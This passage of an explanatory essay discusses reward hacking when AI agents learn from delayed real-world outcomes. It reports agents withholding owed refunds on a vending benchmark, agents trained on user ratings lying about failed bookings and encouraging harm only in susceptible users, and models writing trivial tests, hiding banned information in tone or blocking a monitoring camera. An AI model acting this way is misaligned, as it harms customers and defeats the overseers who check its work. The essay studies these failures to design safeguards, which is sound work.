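Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any step between collecting the data and calculating the reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats scores higher, because real users want working code and react when they don't get it. In their view, each attempted hack therefore alerts developers to a flaw they can fix.

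This is convincing for failures that users notice, such as a request that ends in a broken tool call. It doesn't apply to a security flaw that nobody has found, or to the customer who gave five stars after a false promise of a refund. Cursor noticed even the excess of clarifying questions because it was tracking how often the model edited code.

### A score that left out unpaid refunds

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test for AI agents, scores a model on its final bank balance after it runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that some simulated customers demand refunds. Refund money the agent owes but never pays stays in the balance and raises the score.

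Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund and, after thinking it over, decided not to pay. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 later listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes, which was correct by the test's only measure.

Newer models have behaved in different ways. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports on six runs in which models competed. The winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, paid customers $655 in total, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. During one of the runs, Opus 5 concluded that it could save money by leaving customers' refund requests unanswered, with no obvious penalty for doing so.

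Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 refuses customer refunds and Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. They averaged $9,235 and $10,537 respectively when running the business alone. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied in these tests, averaged $15,515. A high score therefore doesn't require mistreating customers, but comparing different models can't show how much any of them gained by withholding refunds.

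The models in these tests were pursuing a goal they had been given, and Andon Labs did not train them on the score. Training on that score could make the behavior more common, because it would reward every unpaid refund.

Unpaid refunds could be subtracted from the balance, but a real shop would have to find them first. Suppose it finds one in four and deducts $3.50 for each. An agent that withholds a $3.50 refund then loses 88 cents on average and still gains $2.62 overall. The deduction would have to exceed $14 to make withholding unprofitable, and with a penalty that large, each mistaken complaint would also do more damage to the training.

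### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users played by other AI models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one task, a user asked the agent to make a booking, and the tool it used returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by questioning a visit to New York in bad weather.

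In another task, users discussed personal problems. The agent learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when a user would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognize them from personal details in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

Training can favor harmful encouragement that targets only susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 1 point and lowers everyone else's by 1 point. Encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would find about two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. The trained models' scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want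 to hear) also often did not change.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behavior improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead.

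If an agent falsely tells a traveler that it has booked a ticket, late outcomes would expose the lie, because the traveler eventually finds out. They would probably not expose an agent that steers the traveler into staying at home, since that traveler has nothing to complain about.

The experiments used small models and simulated users, some of whom behaved unrealistically, but there is similar evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who judged their answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which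 may have weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

### Penalties for hospital readmissions

Hospitals provide the best-studied example of payment for a late outcome. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to US hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of discharge. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010, first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty later rose from 1% to 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments.

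Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016) reported the results in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. They also tracked observation stays, in which a patient receives hospital care but is officially an outpatient. These stays don't count as readmissions.

| Patients' condition | Readmitted, 2007 | Readmitted, 2015 | Observation stay, 2007 | Observation stay, 2015 |
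|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the penalties | 21.5% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Not covered | 15.3% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 4.2% |

For the covered conditions, readmissions fell by 3.7 percentage points and observation stays rose by 2.1. Two findings suggest that hospitals did not achieve most of the fall by reclassifying patients, although the rise in observation stays was large enough for that. Observation stays rose almost as much for conditions without penalties, and hospitals with larger falls in readmissions did not have larger rises in observation stays.

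Researchers also disagree about whether the program caused additional deaths. A patient who dies at home after discharge can't be readmitted, so the death improves the hospital's readmission rate. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) studied about 8 million hospital stays and found that, after the program began, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster for patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not for those with heart attacks. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) also used Medicare records, and found that deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the program and did not speed up because of it. The answer depends largely on how researchers project the earlier trend, since every hospital under the program faced the new rules at the same time.

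Some of the apparent fall in readmissions may be due to a change in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients as sick as its own. Around the start of 2011, a change in electronic billing standards let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient, which made patients look sicker on paper. If a hospital's readmission rate stays at 20% while its expected rate rises from 20% to 22%, it appears to have improved by 9%.

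Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) estimated that this change accounted for 48% of the apparent fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the covered conditions. After also correcting for different starting rates, they could not distinguish the remaining fall from the fall in comparison groups. They concluded that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

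The same could happen with an AI agent that records how difficult its own cases are. If it labels more of them "complex", its expected complaint rate rises and it looks better without handling them any better. This is another reason to adjust only for facts that were settled before the agent started work on the case.

### When predictions change the data

An agent's decisions affect the outcomes it later learns from, so it can distort its own record without exploiting anything. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, analyzes models that companies retrain on data the models have influenced.

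Suppose 40 of every 1,000 refund requests are fraudulent, or 4%. The agent questions customers more closely when it expects more fraud, and some honest customers give up. Fraudsters never do. Each percentage point of predicted fraud therefore raises the share of fraud among the remaining requests by half a point:

actual share = 4% + 0.5 × predicted share.

If the shop starts with a prediction of 4%, the next batch of data shows 6%. Retraining on that batch leads to 7%, the next round leads to 7.5%, and the numbers eventually settle at 8%. The prediction is now exactly right, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But 40 fraudulent requests make up 8% only if 500 requests remain, so 500 of the 960 honest customers have given up. If they leave without complaining, the late outcomes won't show the damage.

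The loop settles because the data respond weakly to the prediction. If each point of predicted fraud raised the actual share by more than a point, the predictions would keep climbing until something else stopped them. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Retraining converges if

ε < γ / β,

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the model's error curves upward around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the error can change. In the fraud example, with squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5.

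Another kind of loop starts when a system gathers data only where it already expects to find something. Suppose two districts each have 10 crimes a week, which police discover only if they patrol there. One district starts with 11 recorded crimes and the other with 10, and software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes. After ten weeks, the first district has 111 recorded crimes and the second still has 10, although the districts are equally safe.

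*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem. In the paper's model, the software chooses districts at random, in proportion to their recorded crimes. A district with slightly more crime still eventually attracts nearly all the patrols. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it.

The proposed correction is to count discoveries less often in districts that police visit more. Suppose district A has 10 crimes a week and gets 80% of the patrols, while district B has 8 crimes and gets 20%. Police discover 8 crimes in A and 1.6 in B, five times as many in A. The software then keeps each discovery in A with 20% probability and each discovery in B with 80% probability. That leaves 1.6 in A and 1.28 in B, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 8.

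A company can create the same loop if it sends its reviewers to whichever type of case produced the most errors last month. It can make a similar correction if it records each case's chance of review and gives every type of case some chance of being reviewed.

### The case for paying later

Despite these problems, companies may still want to reward late outcomes, because early rewards can be worse. In *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp ask when to pay someone if the quality of their work becomes clear slowly. Waiting provides better information, but most people value money less if they have to wait for it, so the best payment date balances the two.

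Suppose careful work costs a worker $1 in effort per case and reduces the chance of an eventual complaint from 12% to 4%. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus if no complaint has arrived by payday. If payday is the day the case closes, no bonus makes careful work worthwhile, because careful and careless work still look the same.

After 14 days, half of the complaints have arrived, so careful work reduces the chance of a complaint by then from 6% to 2%. The bonus must be at least $1 / 0.04 = $25 to make care worthwhile. After 46 days, 90% of complaints have arrived and a bonus of $13.89 is enough. Waiting until day 92 lowers the bonus only to $12.63. If the extra 46-day wait makes a payment worth 9% less to the worker, the longer delay saves nothing.

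Forcing employers to delay pay for too long can also backfire. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), by the same economists, examines rules for bank managers' bonuses. A moderate compulsory delay can lead to more careful risk management, but a very long one makes motivating managers so expensive that the bank settles for less care.

This reasoning applies more directly to the company that sells an AI agent than to the agent. A shop could withhold part of the seller's fee for 46 days and keep it if a valid complaint arrived. The seller would then profit from finding missing refunds before customers did. A delayed reward is not a hardship for a model in training, although it may be for the developer.

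### The case against optimizing for the long run

An agent rewarded for late outcomes also has an incentive to use early actions to corrupt later measurements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Suppose a support agent first tells a customer to report problems to a mailbox that nobody reads, and then skips the refund. Skipping the refund alone would lead to a complaint, and giving out the wrong address alone would gain nothing, but together they save effort and leave no complaint on record. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both steps, and whoever checks the agent may never notice that they are connected.

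MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the incentive to plan such sequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, the later terms are future rewards and γ is the discount. MONA maximizes only

r₀ + a,

where a is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer. In the refund example, the agent gains nothing by sending the customer to the wrong mailbox unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

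Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three simulations:

- **Programming:** A model wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another AI model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on hidden tests.
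- **Loans:** A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet avoided penalties for mentioning it. It had hidden the information in its tone, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality.
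- **Blocked camera:** An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then scored twice. The fully short-sighted agent did not.

In a further experiment with the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with a result. A fixed copy of a model made the loan decision from each rewritten application, and they used its score as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of the applications. Approval must therefore be based on what an overseer expects, not on what happened. RUDDER would break this rule by penalizing an earlier promise for a later complaint, and so would the restarts that Bansal and colleagues used to train an agent in their simulated business.

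A drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseers fail to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so they would not have approved it. In a business that supplies restaurants, an overseer who didn't know that customers leave after incomplete deliveries might reject the expensive purchases that prevent such deliveries.

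MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as Composer's broken tool calls or a false statement that a refund is on its way. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems and recommended better monitoring first. They also warned against using the monitor's findings as a reward, because a capable agent may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behavior.

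Rewarding late outcomes and using MONA therefore suit different problems. Liang and colleagues reduced misleading advice by letting shoppers rate a chatbot after seeing simulated consequences. The misleading advice was a one-step problem, and the consequences revealed it. Farquhar and colleagues worry about agents that can also influence how the consequences are measured. A company could reduce that danger by rewarding only outcomes from records that the agent cannot alter.

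### Choosing safeguards

Counting missing outcomes as failures works when the agent is responsible for them, as Composer was for its broken tool calls. It works badly when an outcome is missing for a legitimate reason, such as a transfer to a human. If every transfer counts as a failure, the agent will keep cases it can't handle, but if transfers don't count at all, it will transfer everything difficult.

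When some outcomes are missing, a shop can check a random sample of those cases. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 cases have no recorded outcome. The shop calls 20 of those customers, chosen at random, and 10 report an unsolved problem. The shop then counts each of the 20 results five times in training, which gives an estimated 50 failures among the 100. With this weighting, the agent no longer gains on average by keeping outcomes from being recorded, as long as most customers answer and know whether their problem was solved.

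A company can also keep some measures out of the reward. Cursor's editing rate and the hospitals' observation stays were useful because they could reveal a change that the main measure missed. Such a measure becomes less useful once it influences training. The AI judge in the booking experiment was meant to be a safeguard, but because it decided which conversations the agent learned from, the agent learned behavior that the judge didn't catch. Choosing the best of 20 versions by a hidden score has a similar but weaker effect, since it favors any version that happens to score higher than it should. Using the hidden measure to block a release and start an investigation is safer.

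Finally, someone other than the agent's seller can define success, since a seller who charges per resolved case earns more from a generous definition. The readmission penalties show that an outside definition is not enough if the party being judged still supplies the records. Medicare set the rules, but hospitals recorded the diagnoses and decided who was an inpatient. The outside party also needs the power to act. TechRepublic notes that agents in the vending machine contests could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

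The shop could count the refund agent's completed refunds using records from the payment processor, which neither the agent nor its seller controls. The shop could then refuse to pay the seller for any case where the agent promised a refund that the processor never sent.
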